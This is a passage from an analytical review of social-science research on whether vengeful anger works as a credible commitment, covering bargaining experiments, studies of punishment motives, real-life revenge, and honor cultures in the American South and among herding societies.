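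The demand for an even split was already credible, since many people would turn down less than half out of a sense of fairness. The demand for 70 percent was harder to believe, because a responder who meant it would have to turn down an offer of, say, 60 percent and go home with nothing. As the commitment theory predicts, the angry face raised offers in response to the 70 percent demand and made no difference to the even split. If proposers had simply found the angry face unpleasant and wanted to placate the responder, one would expect them to have offered more in both cases.

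The result shows only how proposers reacted to angry expressions. Reed and his colleagues take it as support for the view that these expressions are honest signals, but for that to be true, people who look angry must also be more likely to reject offers. A good actor scowling into a camera could have raised the offers just as well. One would also expect the same result in a population where mimics are still scarce.

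In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) photographed responders before telling them anything about the ultimatum game they were about to play. They then showed other people pairs of photos, each with one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted one, and asked them to pick out the rejecter. They concluded that faces provide a credible signal of destructive behavior. Because the photos were taken first, nobody in them was reacting to an offer or trying to look tough for a proposer. This makes the study a better test than the angry clips of whether people can recognize a disposition, but a worse test of whether they can detect someone faking it.

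### How a threat can create the anger behind it

Bluffing may also be harder to keep up than it looks, because making a threat can change the person who makes it. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, put numbers on the idea that anger comes from unexpected disappointment. They define a person's frustration as the payoff he originally expected minus the best he can still get, or zero if that difference is negative. In their simplest version, called simple anger, he then acts to maximize

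own payoff − *θ* × frustration × other player's payoff,

where *θ* measures how prone to anger he is. The more frustrated he is, the more he will give up to hurt the other player.

*Credible Threats*, by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, applies this to a game about dividing money. Player 1 can share, which gives her $7 and Player 2 $13. If she grabs instead, Player 2 can accept, which leaves her with $17 and him with $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose *θ* is 0.03 and Player 2 thinks there is a 40 percent chance she will share. He plans to accept if she grabs, so he expects $7 on average. When she grabs, the most he can get is $3, which is $4 less than he expected, so his frustration is 4. Wiping out her $17 is worth 0.03 × 4 × 17, or about $2, to him, but punishing would cost him $3, so he accepts.

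Suppose he first threatens to punish her and thinks she believes him. He puts the chance that she will share at 80 percent and plans to punish her if she doesn't, so he expects $10.40. If she grabs after all, his frustration is 7.4, and wiping out her $17 is worth about $3.80 to him, so he punishes her. His temper and the payoffs are the same as before, but making the threat raised his hopes so much that his disappointment leads him to carry it out. Schelling's buyer needed a third party to hold his bet, but here talk is enough as long as both players take it seriously.

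Battigalli and colleagues also consider two versions in which people direct their anger only at whoever caused their frustration, or only at someone who meant to cause it. Under simple anger, someone who has hit his thumb with a hammer could take it out on whoever is standing nearby, which would do little for deterrence. In all three versions, an anger-prone player who moves second does at least as well materially as one who isn't prone to anger. But this result holds in equilibrium, where players who don't randomize predict each other correctly, so nobody ends up frustrated. Like Friedman and Singh's avengers in a world without accidents, these players never lose anything by retaliating, because they never have to do it.

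Threats sometimes fail with real players, and some of those who made them then pay to punish. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith had 294 people play 20 rounds of the game against changing partners, and in half of the sessions Player 2 could send Player 1 a message. Player 1s shared 58 percent of the time with messages and 41 percent without. A little over half of the messages contained threats. In the basic version of the game, Player 1s shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after any other message. When Player 1s grabbed, 43 percent of Player 2s who had made a threat punished them, compared with 18 percent of those who had sent another kind of message.

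This support is weaker than it looks, because people chose whether to make a threat, and those who meant to punish anyway may have been more likely to make one. The overall punishment rate suggests this, since it was 30 percent both with and without messages. However, that figure covers only rounds in which Player 1 grabbed, and threats may have deterred Player 1s who would otherwise have grabbed from the angriest partners. Player 2s also reported in every round how likely they were to punish a grab, which avoids this problem. In the basic game, their average answer was 38 percent without messages and 45 percent with them. So being able to make threats probably made people somewhat more willing to punish, but the reason may not be anger, since some people may just dislike going back on their word.

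Even so, more than half of the people whose threats had failed backed down. In sessions without messages, 65 percent of Player 2s punished a grab in the basic game when punishing cost them $1, but only 8 percent did when it cost $5. This sharp drop is very different from the behaviour of the theory's unconditional avenger, who would punish at any price.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an early draft of the same work, summarizes several of them. Persson found that unexpected losses upset people without changing what they did, which fits the versions of the theory that require someone to blame. Aina and colleagues found that people with high expectations punished more when they decided on the spot, but not when they had to say beforehand how they would respond to each offer. This is roughly what one would expect if people have to be angry,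 and not just imagine being angry, before they will give up money to hurt someone. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment, only five people who made threats had an opportunity to carry them out, and only one did.

### Provocation

If insults reliably enrage someone, his opponents can use them to control him. Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes the 2006 World Cup match in which the Italian player Marco Materazzi made a crude remark about Zinedine Zidane's sister. Zidane head-butted him and had to leave the field, and Italy won. The economists Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas wondered whether people deliberately provoke their opponents in this way.

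Gneezy and Imas (2014), in *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions*, first showed that anger improves people's performance in some contests and worsens it in others. When they then let competitors anger their opponents, competitors did so more often if anger would hurt the opponent's performance, which suggests they foursaw its effects. In one contest, 140 young men competed on grip strength, where anger helps, so a sensible competitor would avoid provoking an opponent. All 260 participants were male undergraduates, according to Tarlach (2014) in *Angering Your Opponent Is a Good Strategy*, so the result may not hold for everyone.

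The commitment theory assumes that aggressors want to avoid retaliation, but a provoker wants it, because someone else will punish the avenger for it or because the avenger will fight badly. So a vengeful disposition can attract some attacks while it deters others. Suppose that revenge does the avenger as much harm as the original injury, so that he comes out ahead only if he suffers less than half as many attacks as a meek person. If his temper deters 60 percent of ordinary attacks, he is ahead. But if it also attracts provocations equal to 15 percent of the attacks that a meek person suffers, he suffers 55 percent as many attacks and would be better off meek. A temper is therefore worth more where retaliation is legal and depends mostly on strength than where a referee punishes it.

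### What anger costs a negotiator

Negotiation researchers have repeatedly found that people concede more to an angry counterpart. In many of these experiments, however, the angry party was a computer program or an actor, neither of which has to live with the deal afterwards. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, a set of four studies by Campagna, Mislin, Kong and Bottom, examined how negotiators who faked anger fared both during the bargaining and after it. Faking anger gained them little in the negotiation and put them at a considerable and lasting disadvantage in later dealings, an effect the researchers call "blowback."

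Part of the damage comes from how angry negotiators feel afterwards. In five studies, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom (2019, *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*) found that people who had used anger as a tactic felt guilty about how they had treated the other side and felt less trusted by them. When carrying out the agreement, they tried to make up for it by cooperating more, even at their own expense, which in effect gave back some of what their anger had won. Bottom is just as doubtful that feigned rage works for heads of state, and notes in WashU's *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating* that it did not work for Richard Nixon.

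These findings moderately support the commitment theory because they suggest that people who fake anger face a penalty, in guilt and blowback. Without some such penalty, mimics would drive out avengers. But it helps avengers only if it is smaller for real anger than for fake anger. If people who were truly furious also feel guilty afterwards and make amends, the penalty falls on both types and does nothing to separate them. Blowback also depends on the two sides dealing with each other again, so someone who bluffs a stranger once will escape most of it.

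## Whether people take revenge to deter or to give offenders what they deserve

The commitment theory can be true even if avengers talk about justice and not about prevention, because what someone wants is a separate question from why he came to want it. As explained in the first section, wanting to give offenders what they deserve can back up a threat better than wanting to deter them, because the first desire persists after deterrence has failed.

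The theory may then fit anything avengers do, so it helps to separate three claims about deterrence. The first is that people take revenge deliberately to prevent further harm. If so, they shouldn't give anything up for revenge that nobody will ever learn about, and they should punish more harshly when an offense is easy to get away with. The second is that people think only about what offenders deserve, but their feelings respond to whatever makes revenge effective. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak hold a view of this kind, proposing that the mind has a revenge system that evolved to deter. The urge for revenge should then be stronger when there is an audience or when the offender can learn a lesson. The third is the commitment theory, which makes a cruder prediction: people should sometimes retaliate even when it can do no good, because a vengeful disposition has to be hard to switch off.

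### Punishing someone who will never find out

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014), Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr tested whether people would pay to punish someone who would never know about it. Their game had a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each received 5 Swiss francs and could entrust them to the trustee, who then received between two and six times that amount. The trustee returned nothing, a quarter or half to one of them, while a computer decided what the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice the amount spent.

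In the open version, the trustee later got a letter saying whether the punisher had punished him and by how much. In the hidden version, he got no such letter and couldn't work this out from his earnings, because he didn't know how much he had received or how much the computer had given back. Punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. In some games, the computer made all the trustee's decisions, so he wasn't to blame for a bad return.

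Different motives predict different answers to the question of whether punishers will spend more after a return of nothing than after a fair one:

| Punisher's motive | Open punishment | Hidden punishment | Computer decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 games against different people. They punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden. They also punished trustees more for choosing to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice for them, so spite and dislike of inequality can't explain all of the hidden punishment. Fairness had a medium to large effect on how much they spent on punishment in secret (Cohen's *d* = 0.74) and a large effect when the trustee would find out (*d* = 0.99). Punishers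 also punished trustees who had cheated someone else, but less often and less severely than when they were the victims.

Afterwards, the punishers rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 out of 5 on average and retribution at only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence highly tended to spend more on open punishment relative to hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But retribution ratings were almost unrelated to how much people punished in secret (0.02). The reported p-values imply that these correlations come from fewer than half of the 111 men, so the study could have missed a modest relation. Even so, asking avengers about their motives looks like a poor way to find out whether they punish to deter or to give offenders what they deserve.

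This is good evidence against the claim that people punish only to prevent further harm. Why they spent more on open punishment is less clear. They may have wanted to teach the trustee a lesson, but Crockett and colleagues point out that learning of a punishment also hurts, so someone who only wanted him to suffer would have a reason to let him know. *Does suffering suffice?*, a paper on whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, raises a rival explanation for the hidden punishment, which is that people may protect their reputation out of habit even when nobody is watching. It also notes that many people, but not most, punish in secret.

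Crockett and colleagues treat hidden punishment as having no deterrent value, because the trustee can't learn from it. But in the commitment theory, deterrence happens before the offense. A thief who knows that people often retaliate in secret has a reason not to steal, even if he would never find out which of his later misfortunes was the retaliation. For this knowledge to spread, somebody has to see some acts of revenge, but not all of them.

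### What moves people when they choose a sentence

A punisher who wanted to deter would be harsher on crimes that are hard to detect. If a thief gains $100 and has an even chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than $200 will deter him. If he has one chance in ten of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $1,000. Someone who cares only about giving the thief what he deserves would set the same fine in both cases.

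Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, gave Princeton students short descriptions of crimes and asked how severely to punish the offenders. The first study had 336 students. In one version, the offender had either embezzled money or illegally dumped toxic waste for profit. In another, he had always embezzled, either to help his company's underpaid workers overseas or to pay for gambling and a lavish life. The researchers also varied either how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get.

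On a seven-point scale of severity, punishments averaged 5.4 for the more blameworthy offender (slightly more than a year in jail) and 4.1 for the less blameworthy one (several months). Detection and publicity together made a difference of about 0.1, which was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 329 students recognized that the hard-to-detect crime was much harder to detect, rating it 5.6 out of 7 against 2.8 for the other, but still ignored this when choosing a sentence. The researchers then asked 96 of them to sentence the offender twice more, once to give him what he deserved and once to deter. The average sentence was 3.7 when they aimed to give him what he deserved, almost the same as their original 3.8. It rose to 4.8 when they aimed to deter, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. They seem to have taken deterrence to mean being tougher in general.

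In a third study, 351 students rated how much effort a company should put into preventing embezzlement and into catching the culprit. They favored prevention, rating it 5.5 out of 7 against 4.2 for catching the culprit. But they put more into prevention when the embezzler's motives were worse, and not when the crime was hard to detect. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples, where people supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences. In Science News' *Why people punish*, Carlsmith says that people don't seem to know why they punish.

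Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks because Carlsmith and colleagues treat the seriousness of a crime as relevant only to desert. Someone who wants to deter also has reason to punish serious crimes more, since there is more harm to prevent and, if the offender gains more, it takes a larger penalty to deter him. The version in which the offender embezzled in both cases avoids most of this problem. In that version, the worse motive raised the average from 3.7 to 4.5, less than the 1.4-point difference between toxic dumping and embezzlement. Desert still matters, but less than the overall figures suggest.

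The Princeton students were also choosing official sentences for strangers who had done nothing to them. In *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022) studied something closer to everyday revenge by asking 308 British adults about an offense at a party. Participants thought a severe offense deserved more punishment than a mild one (5.28 against 4.35 out of 7). Whether many guests would see their reaction made no difference, but participants in both conditions thought it would be about equally visible, so this doesn't show that audiences are unimportant. In a Chinese study with a similar design, *Analysis of personal psychological motivation and social psychological motivation of Retaliatory Justice*, participants likewise didn't notice the intended difference in how hard a crime was to detect. The Princeton results are more convincing because those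 students did notice the difference.

Molho and colleagues also asked how people would punish the offender. People much preferred gossip and exclusion (3.71) to confronting him (2.33), and a more severe offense raised both ratings by about 0.6. This preference is hard for the commitment theory to explain, since someone who punishes behind an offender's back avoids counter-revenge but doesn't become known as someone to be careful with. But the victims in these stories were other people, and people are more willing to confront someone who has wronged them personally.

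Molho and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people punished more when others were watching and preferred to punish those they expected to deal with again. Together with the hidden punishment, these results suggest that an audience strengthens the urge to retaliate but isn't needed to produce it.

If people judge revenge by what the offender deserves, their attitudes to it should also depend on their moral values. Wang, Law and colleagues surveyed 299 people online for *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (accepted in 2026). People who cared more about fairness and preventing harm were less inclined to take revenge themselves (a correlation of −0.21). Those who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to accept revenge as a principle of punishment (0.37), but no more inclined to take it themselves.

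The pattern changed when the researchers asked 852 other people about a victim of sexual assault whose friends had attacked the perpetrator or exposed him online. People who cared about fairness and preventing harm found this revenge slightly *more* justified, which makes sense if they were thinking about what the perpetrator deserved. But the surveys measured opinions, not acts, and didn't vary whether revenge would prevent anything. Participants considered exposing him online more justified than attacking him, perhaps because exposure warns other people or just because it is less violent.

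### What the offender has to understand

In *What makes revenge sweet*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) compared two hypotheses about what satisfies victims. On the "comparative suffering" hypothesis, seeing the offender suffer is enough, even if the cause is bad luck. On the "understanding" hypothesis, victims are satisfied when the offender shows that he knows why they took revenge. In the experiment, the offender suffered either through the victim's revenge or through fate, and he either did or didn't show that he understood the reason. The researchers then measured how readily participants recognized words related to aggression, assuming that such words stay on people's minds until they achieve an aggressive goal. The results indicated that participants had achieved their goal when they had chosen revenge and the offender understood why.

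In *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (2011), Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt report three more experiments, which again found much stronger support for the understanding hypothesis. The researchers tricked students into thinking a fellow student had treated them unfairly, as Jarrett explains in *What makes revenge sweet?* (2011). Jarrett also quotes Adam Smith, who thought revenge was imperfect unless it made the offender see the wrong he had done.

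Victims may want an offender to change his attitude as well as understand the punishment. In three studies that Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer report in *Get the Message*, victims' satisfaction depended on how the offender responded to punishment, and they were most satisfied when he did both. "It is not the act itself that makes punishment satisfying," Funk says in *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014). Fischer, Twardawski, Strelan and Gollwitzer describe later work for SPSP, an association of social psychologists, in which victims became more willing to reconcile when the offender said he wouldn't do it again, and also when he said he respected them and thought them competent.

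These findings are roughly what we would expect if the desire for revenge served to change other people's behavior, since it would then last only until the offender had learned his lesson. But believers in retribution can also accept them, by holding that an offender who thinks he is merely unlucky hasn't yet answered for what he did, and that remorse is part of what he deserves.

The findings are also hard to reconcile with the hidden punishment, since Crockett's punishers paid for revenge that could never make the offender understand anything. Perhaps they weren't seeking satisfaction. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes studies by Gollwitzer and Bushman in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood.

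### How avengers feel afterwards

Revenge often brings less satisfaction than avengers expect. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert let participants take money from a player who had cheated in a game. Those who did so felt worse than people expected to feel, partly because punishing the cheater kept him on their minds. Funk and colleagues found that people could predict their satisfaction accurately if they knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment. So avengers may misjudge how they will feel because they imagine an offender who understands, then get one who says nothing. Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge has a "low chance of being successful or satisfying."

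Later experiments have found that revenge brings mixed feelings. In *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter*, participants punished people with bursts of noise, and the researchers measured their immediate feelings indirectly instead of asking about them. Participants who wanted revenge reacted more positively after punishing someone who had provoked them than after punishing someone who hadn't, but they reacted most positively when they punished nobody. The researchers called revenge "neither wholly sweet nor wholly bitter," according to idw, a German science news service. Wang and colleagues review other studies in which revenge brought some relief, but remorse or fear of counter-revenge often followed.

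Enjoying revenge also changes how other people see the avenger. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* reports four experiments with 2,039 participants. Observers judged victims who took revenge as less moral than those who didn't, especially if they took pleasure in it. But they also judged avengers who showed pleasure to be more competent than those who showed displeasure. Someone who wants to deter attacks may benefit from seeming competent, even if they also seem less moral.

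Disappointment after revenge does little to weaken the commitment theory. In Collins's example, the customer's threat to complain would be just as credible if she expected satisfaction from complaining but never got it. A customer who foresaw the disappointment might decide not to complain, so overestimating the pleasure of revenge could make threats more believable. But this would work only if avengers didn't learn from experience, and nobody has shown that the mistake evolved for this purpose.

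### Revenge outside the laboratory

In most experiments, participants retaliate within minutes and with the same kind of harm they suffered. In *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) asked people about revenge they had taken outside the lab. Of 1,767 members of a representative Dutch panel, 1,170 had felt vengeful at some time, and 440 of these had taken revenge. The researchers analyzed descriptions from 139 avengers.

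Only 14 percent of the avengers had retaliated within a minute. About 65 percent had waited at least a day and 48 percent at least a week, and they tended to wait longer when they couldn't respond at once. Ninety people described a single offense and a single act of revenge, and the two fell into the same category, such as violence, gossip or damage to property, in only 25 of these cases. The most common form of revenge, at about 20 percent of the acts, was to ignore or reject the offender or break off contact with him. Independent raters judged the offenses and the revenge about equally severe, at 3.26 and 3.32 out of 7. The avengers rated the offenses 5.86 and their own revenge 2.80, a difference in perception that could easily start a cycle of retaliation.

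Elshout and colleagues argue that revenge is poorly suited to deterrence when it comes late and differs in kind from the offense, because the offender may not connect the two. They suggest that many avengers want to restore their self-esteem or sense of power, and revenge doesn't have to be quick or proportionate to do that.

The delay seems less damaging than they suggest. A dog may not connect a punishment with something it did last week, but a person can, especially if the avenger tells him. The delay also counters the first section's objection that anger fades too quickly to back up a threat. If people never retaliated after the first day, an offender would only have to keep out of the way for a day, but many grudges in this sample lasted longer. However, the sample contains only people who retaliated, and 730 of the 1,170 who had felt vengeful had never taken revenge. So an offender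 may usually be right to expect that his victim will do nothing.

Revenge also doesn't have to resemble the offense to deter. An avenger who can choose his method can pick one that hurts the offender a lot and himself very little. It matters more whether the offender recognizes it as revenge. Someone who stops getting invitations may never guess why, and then neither he nor anyone else learns to be more careful. The study didn't establish how often this happened, or whether offenders behaved better afterwards. It may also overstate the delay, since people who snap back at an insult may not remember doing so as revenge.

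Revenge may be worthwhile overall even if some of it can't deter anyone. In the inequality from the first section, an avenger loses *H* + *R* each time someone harms him, where *H* is the original harm and *R* is what he loses by taking revenge. Suppose that *H* and *R* are equal and that one act of revenge in five can't deter anyone. If he could skip those acts, his average loss per attack would fall to *H* + 0.8*R*, and his temper would have to prevent 44 percent of attacks instead of 50 percent for him to break even. Selection would favor skipping them if this had no side effects, but the gain would disappear if letting some injuries pass led people to attack him a ninth more often.

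Hidden punishment, indifference to detection rates and late revenge are strong evidence against the idea that people take revenge deliberately to deter, but only weak evidence against the idea that revenge evolved because it deters. They don't confirm the evolutionary explanation either, because people who retaliate to restore their self-esteem would also take revenge that deters no one, in much the same way. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing how often people attack those they know to be vengeful with how often they attack everyone else, which none of these studies did.

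## Honor cultures and the reputation for answering insults

A vengeful temper deters only people who know about it, and in a culture of honor people make a point of knowing who has one. A man's standing depends on his reputation for answering insults and threats, by force if necessary, and he loses respect if he lets one pass. Researchers have mostly studied honor among men. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that such cultures arise where wealth is easy to steal and the state is too weak to protect it.

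### Why a small insult matters

Herding societies are a main example of honor cultures. Thieves can drive away a whole herd in one night, but they can't take a farmer's field. If the nearest sheriff is days away, a herder's best protection is a reputation for going after thieves and hurting them. In The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, Nisbett says herders spread this reputation through public quarrels.

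When a man's reputation protects him from thieves, he has a reason to fight over things that are worth nothing in themselves. Suppose that thieves take five sheep a year from a man who lets things pass and only one from a man who doesn't. If ignoring an insult in front of the village would mark him as soft for three years, he would lose 12 more sheep. He does better to fight unless he expects to lose more than that by fighting. A thief can also use an insult as a low-risk test, to get some idea of what the man would do about a stolen sheep before taking one.

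So far this is the ordinary concern for reputation that the first section described, and it doesn't require anger. Honor adds a further penalty, because a man's family and neighbors despise him for backing down, whether or not anyone steals from him later. This penalty works like the bet Schelling's house buyer made with a third party, except that a whole village is much harder to buy off.

### Killings in the American South

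Nisbett and Cohen used this idea to explain why the American South has long been more violent than the North. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996) write in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* that many southern settlers came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain that had been lawless for centuries. They moved to a frontier where law enforcement was inadequate, corrupt or too far away. According to a North Carolina proverb, every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth."

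If honor explains southern violence, the South should have more killings that grow out of quarrels than the North, but not more killings by robbers. Cohen and colleagues report that, among white men, the South exceeds the North only in homicides that follow an argument or conflict, and not in those committed during another felony, such as a robbery or burglary. In opinion surveys, white southern men are more willing than white northern men to say that a man may kill to defend his house, or to approve of a man punching a drunk who bumps into him and his wife, but they are no more likely to agree that many people learn only through violence.

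*A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2014) reports that from 1980 to 2007, the homicide rate for white offenders was 2.8 times as high in the Deep South as in northern states. For black offenders it was 1.4 times as high, and that difference has not been statistically significant since the end of the 1980s. According to Cohen (1998), the West also has far more homicides than the North, which fits the theory because the West had a lawless frontier too.

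### The bump in the hallway

Cohen and colleagues insulted some southerners to study how individuals respond, which homicide rates can't show. They ran three experiments with 83, 173 and 148 white male students at the University of Michigan. They counted students as southern if they had lived in the South for at least six years, though on average the southerners had spent at least 80 percent of their lives there.

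Each student had to walk down a long hallway to drop off a form. In one group, a man secretly working for the researchers bumped each student with his shoulder on the way and called him an "asshole." The other students made the same walk without being insulted.

In the first experiment, observers pretending to do homework in the hallway rated how the insulted students reacted. About 65 percent of the northerners looked more amused than angry, compared with 15 percent of the southerners. The students then finished a story in which a man tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. In the second experiment, the researchers took saliva samples to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance. In the third, a 6-foot-3, 250-pound man strode toward the student down the middle of the hallway, which had room for only one person to pass. He estimated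 how close the student got before giving way. A smaller man then shook the student's hand and rated how domineering he seemed.

| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the story a violent ending | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
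| Distance at which he gave way (inches) | 37 | 108 | 59 | 75 |
| How domineering he seemed | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

The hormone results are the best known, but they are weaker than they look. Cohen and colleagues found that cortisol and testosterone rose significantly more in insulted southerners than in the other three groups combined. However, individuals varied so widely that, judging by the published means and standard deviations, insulted southerners differed from southerners who had not been insulted by only about 1 standard error for cortisol and 1.4 for testosterone. Researchers usually look for a difference of about 2. The story endings and the hallway encounter are much better evidence that the insult changed how southerners behaved.

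However, insulted southerners didn't see more anger in photographs of faces, expect more fights in ambiguous stories, or volunteer for stronger electric shocks to show how tough they were. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an insult readies southerners for further challenges rather than making them hostile in general. This is plausible, although they worked out some of the explanation after seeing the results.

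The third experiment also asked students to guess how manly, brave and tough the smaller man thought they were. Southerners he had seen being insulted guessed an average of 3.05 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for southerners who had been insulted without witnesses or not insulted at all. For northerners the averages were 3.34 and 3.47. The insult didn't change how students from either region rated themselves. This is evidence against the alternative explanation in the previous section that people retaliate to restore their self-esteem, at least for insults of this kind.

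However, southerners generally reacted just as strongly when nobody else had seen the insult. If they cared only about their reputation, an insult without witnesses should have bothered them less. Cohen and colleagues suspect that their public insult was too mild a test because the witnesses were strangers. Growing up in a culture of honor may also give people a temper that flares whether or not anyone is watching, as the commitment theory predicts.

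The samples included only 41, 62 and 60 southerners, and the researchers had to loosen their definition of "southern" to find that many. Southerners were also in the minority at Michigan, which might have made them touchier. Cohen and colleagues thought it important to repeat the experiments at a southern university. Cohen's group has since reported further laboratory results in the same direction. In one study, southern students dealing with a persistently annoying person were more polite than northerners at first, but later became more openly angry. Because these results come from the same group, independent replication is still needed.

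### Scots-Irish settlers and weak institutions

Grosjean tested the historical part of the theory. The Scots-Irish were Protestants from Ulster, mostly of Scottish descent, and more than 200,000 of them moved to America between 1717 and 1775. Grosjean grouped them with settlers from Scotland and used the 1790 census to find the combined group's share of the population in 147 counties. She compared these shares with homicide rates from 2000 to 2007.

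In the Deep South, each additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers in 1790 goes with a homicide rate among white offenders that is 25 percent higher today, or 18 percent higher in comparisons of counties within the same state. There is no such relationship in the North, or anywhere for German settlers, who came at about the same time and for similar reasons. Counties with more Scots-Irish settlers don't consistently have more robberies or arrests for drunkenness either. The extra killings are mostly between acquaintances, as one would expect if men were defending their reputations, though this result is barely significant in comparisons within states.

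The effect is too large for the settlers' descendants to have produced alone. In the Deep South, one percentage point of the whole population in 1790 was about two points of the white population. If the settlers' descendants were still 2 percent of white people and everyone else killed at the normal rate, the descendants would have to kill at more than 13 times that rate to raise the total by 25 percent. Even in the 17th- and 18th-century records from New England and Virginia that Grosjean cites, Scots-Irish settlers were slightly less than 4 percent of the population and are blamed for 18 percent of homicides, which is less than five times their share. Either their neighbors adopted their code, as historians have suggested, or the Scots-Irish settled in places that were violent for some other reason.

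Grosjean argues that the code survived only where the law was weak. The Scots-Irish were just as violent in New England, but northern courts and other public institutions soon took over settling disputes. She measures the strength of local institutions by a county's age in 1790 and its number of newspapers per person in 1840. Scots-Irish settlement predicts more homicides today in counties where these figures are low, but the relationship weakens or disappears where they are high. For white offenders, the newspaper result holds, but the result for county age isn't statistically significant.

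These measures are indirect, and only about 40 of the counties were in the Deep South. Grosjean uses the distance to a river crossing on the settlers' main route, among other things, to test whether the most violent settlers had chosen the most violent places. The results hold up, which makes this explanation less likely.

The evidence from American counties supports the part of the theory about weak states better than the part about herding. In a 2010 draft of *A History of Violence*, Grosjean reported that the effect of Scots-Irish settlement on violence was stronger in counties with many pigs and sheep, and took this as confirmation that the culture of honor came from herding. But according to a footnote in the published version, livestock numbers alone don't predict violence. Livestock strengthens the effect of Scots-Irish settlement in the South, but not in the sample as a whole.

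### Herding around the world

The American South is a single case, and many things set it apart. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) report a worldwide test in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, first published in 2021 as *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*. They estimate how much of each ethnic group's living traditionally came from herd animals, and link this to deadly conflicts between 1989 and 2016 in the territories of about 7,000 language groups. They leave out wars between states. Most of the events are small, and the median clash involving a government killed two people.

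Within the same country, groups whose ancestors relied more on herding have more conflict today. The effect is modest, since one standard deviation more herding goes with about a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict. Groups with a herding tradition are no more likely than others to have a conflict after a year of peace, but they are much more likely to have another after a year with one. In monthly data, the difference is largest in the month after a clash and gone by about the fourth month.

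Cao and colleagues also searched about 130,000 descriptions of conflicts in Africa for words connected with revenge. Groups with a herding tradition were more likely to have had at least one conflict described with such words, but not more likely to have had only conflicts described without them. This test is flawed because only 1,973 descriptions mentioned revenge, and a group with hundreds of recorded clashes is more likely to have one of them than a group with ten, whatever its culture. A comparison of individual clashes is more convincing. Descriptions that mention herding are more likely to mention revenge as well.

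In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, people in districts with more herding ancestry said they were more willing to take revenge for unjust treatment, even if it left them worse off. Among roughly 1,100 ethnic groups, those that relied more on herding also told more folk stories about revenge.

The timing is ambiguous evidence for the commitment theory. Herders face about as many first attacks as other people, though one might expect fewer if their reputations scare off attackers. Cao and colleagues regard this as consistent with deterrence, since people who retaliate so readily don't start out with more conflict. If herders are more tempting targets, deterrence could be bringing the rate of attacks on them down to normal. But the same figures would result if a vengeful reputation deterred nobody and herders were no more tempting than anyone else. Distinguishing these explanations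 would require knowing how often people would attack herders who had no such reputation.

Another explanation for fights involving herders is ecological. McGuirk and Nunn (2025) show that when the rains fail, herders who move with the seasons may reach farmland before the harvest, and their animals damage the crops. Cao and colleagues find that this explains only part of the conflict. Herding groups that don't migrate also have more conflict, though not significantly more with governments in the worldwide data, and the link between herding and conflict appears both in and out of the growing season.

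### Poverty, slavery and heat

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge evidence for older explanations of southern violence, such as poverty, slavery and the hot climate, but they consider honor the best single explanation.

Poverty alone is a weak alternative explanation. Counties with more Scots-Irish settlers were, if anything, richer and better educated, and Grosjean's results hold when she controls for income, inequality and schooling. The southerners in the third Michigan experiment had a median family income of $90,000 to $100,000, slightly higher than the northerners'. It is also unclear why poverty would lead to more killings over insults but not more during robberies.

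The split between types of homicide doesn't rule out heat as an explanation, because heat could make people quick to quarrel. But the students all faced the insult in the same building in Michigan, and Grosjean's comparisons within states remove much of the difference in climate. In the worldwide data, higher temperatures go with more conflict, but controlling for temperature doesn't change the effect of herding.

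Slavery is harder to rule out as an explanation. Grosjean controls for the number of enslaved people in each county in 1790, and Cao and colleagues control for whether a group traditionally practiced slavery. The main result holds in both studies. But slavery may also have helped keep southern courts and politics weak, and weak institutions are a central part of Grosjean's explanation. If slavery partly worked through weak institutions, statistical controls can't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

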